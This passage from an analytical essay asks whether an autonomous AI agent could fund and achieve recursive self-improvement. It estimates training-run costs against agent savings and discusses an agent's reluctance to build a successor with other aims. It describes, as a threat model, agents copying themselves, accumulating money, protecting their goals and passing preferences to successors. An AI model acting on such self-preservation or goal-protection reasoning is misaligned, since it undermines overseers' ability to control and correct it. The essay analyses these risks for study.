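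METR's findings at Anthropic have since given the optimists about software some better evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour, without a matching acceleration in compute, rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because extra labour should have made little difference if compute were already the binding limit. But he thinks compute could still become the limit somewhat later, and that some methods may show their advantages only in very large training runs. He raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion only moderately, and wrote that it "still could go either way".

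Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same report. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on *r* and the experiments, and we can't infer from a single doubling in speed whether the next will take more or less time. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without compounding.

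None of this evidence comes from an agent with little hardware. Anthropic's AI works alongside experienced researchers with an enormous supply of chips. An agent with eight chips would almost immediately run out of experiments it could do, and it couldn't test a method that works only at large scale. More hardware would probably help such an agent, but it would need a great deal more.

### Paying for a training run

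A rough price for a leading training run comes from two figures already given. A one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of the largest now running, costs around $8.5 million per megawatt a year, and training a leading model takes about three months. If the run used the whole site,

- 1,000 megawatts × $8.5 million = $8.5 billion a year
- $8.5 billion ÷ 4 ≈ $2.1 billion for the run

Some leading models surely cost less than this, because developers don't always give a whole site to one run. A customer renting the site would pay more, because the owner would want a profit. The next table shows how long an agent would have to save.

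| Yearly profit | What it corresponds to | Years to save $2.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | the best simulated vending machine | 140,000 |
| $120,000 | the earlier example of an agent with a $10,000 monthly surplus | 17,500 |
| $100 million | a successful medium-sized company | 21 |
| $492 million | 4,096 copies with a $10,000 monthly surplus each | about 4 |

Only an agent that had already made thousands of copies of itself, or built a large business, could afford such a training run. Even then, the price might rise faster than the agent could save. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models rose about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. If the price only doubled every year, an agent saving $100 million a year would still fall further behind each year. It would also have to pay for experiments to work out what to train, which can cost more than the final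 run.

The agent could try to train a less capable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, which was close to the best of its time in late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that is $8.4 million, or 70 years of savings for the agent that saves $120,000 a year. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training methods have recently improved about threefold a year, so two years later the same result might cost about $930,000, or just under eight years of savings. But the resulting model would be worse than ones the agent could have downloaded for free. As long as companies keep giving away strong models, a small agent has little reason to train one from scratch.

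### A successor with other aims

An agent that paid to train a new model could end up with a more capable rival, because training doesn't automatically give a model the aims of whoever orders it. OpenAI says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to recursive self-improvement with models that reliably share people's aims. An agent would face the same difficulty with a much smaller research budget.

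The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI clever enough to see why people should fear a more capable AI with different goals should see that it has the same reason to fear its own successor. In that case, two of Omohundro's drives, self-improvement and the protection of goals, conflict.

The risk is smaller for the cheaper kinds of improvement. An agent that edits its notes or tools keeps the same weights, and can restore the old files if something goes wrong. An agent that switches models would keep an aim written in its instructions, provided the new model follows them as the old one did, but would lose an aim that came from the old model's training.

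Further training falls in between. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers, with no mention of animals. When they trained a second copy of the original model on those lists, it named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the second model came from a different starting point. So a model may be able to pass on a preference, perhaps by accident, to another model with the same starting point, but have much more trouble doing so with one trained from scratch. The preference in this experiment was also far simpler than a plan to control computers.

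Salib's argument may not hold for long. A sufficiently capable AI might work out how to give a successor its own aims, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. It might also risk building a successor because it expected a competitor, or its own developer, to replace it anyway. The argument applies only to an agent that has aims to protect and thinks ahead about them. If an owner told an obedient agent to train the best model it could, the agent would have no reason to hesitate, and both the owner and the agent might not know what the new model would do.
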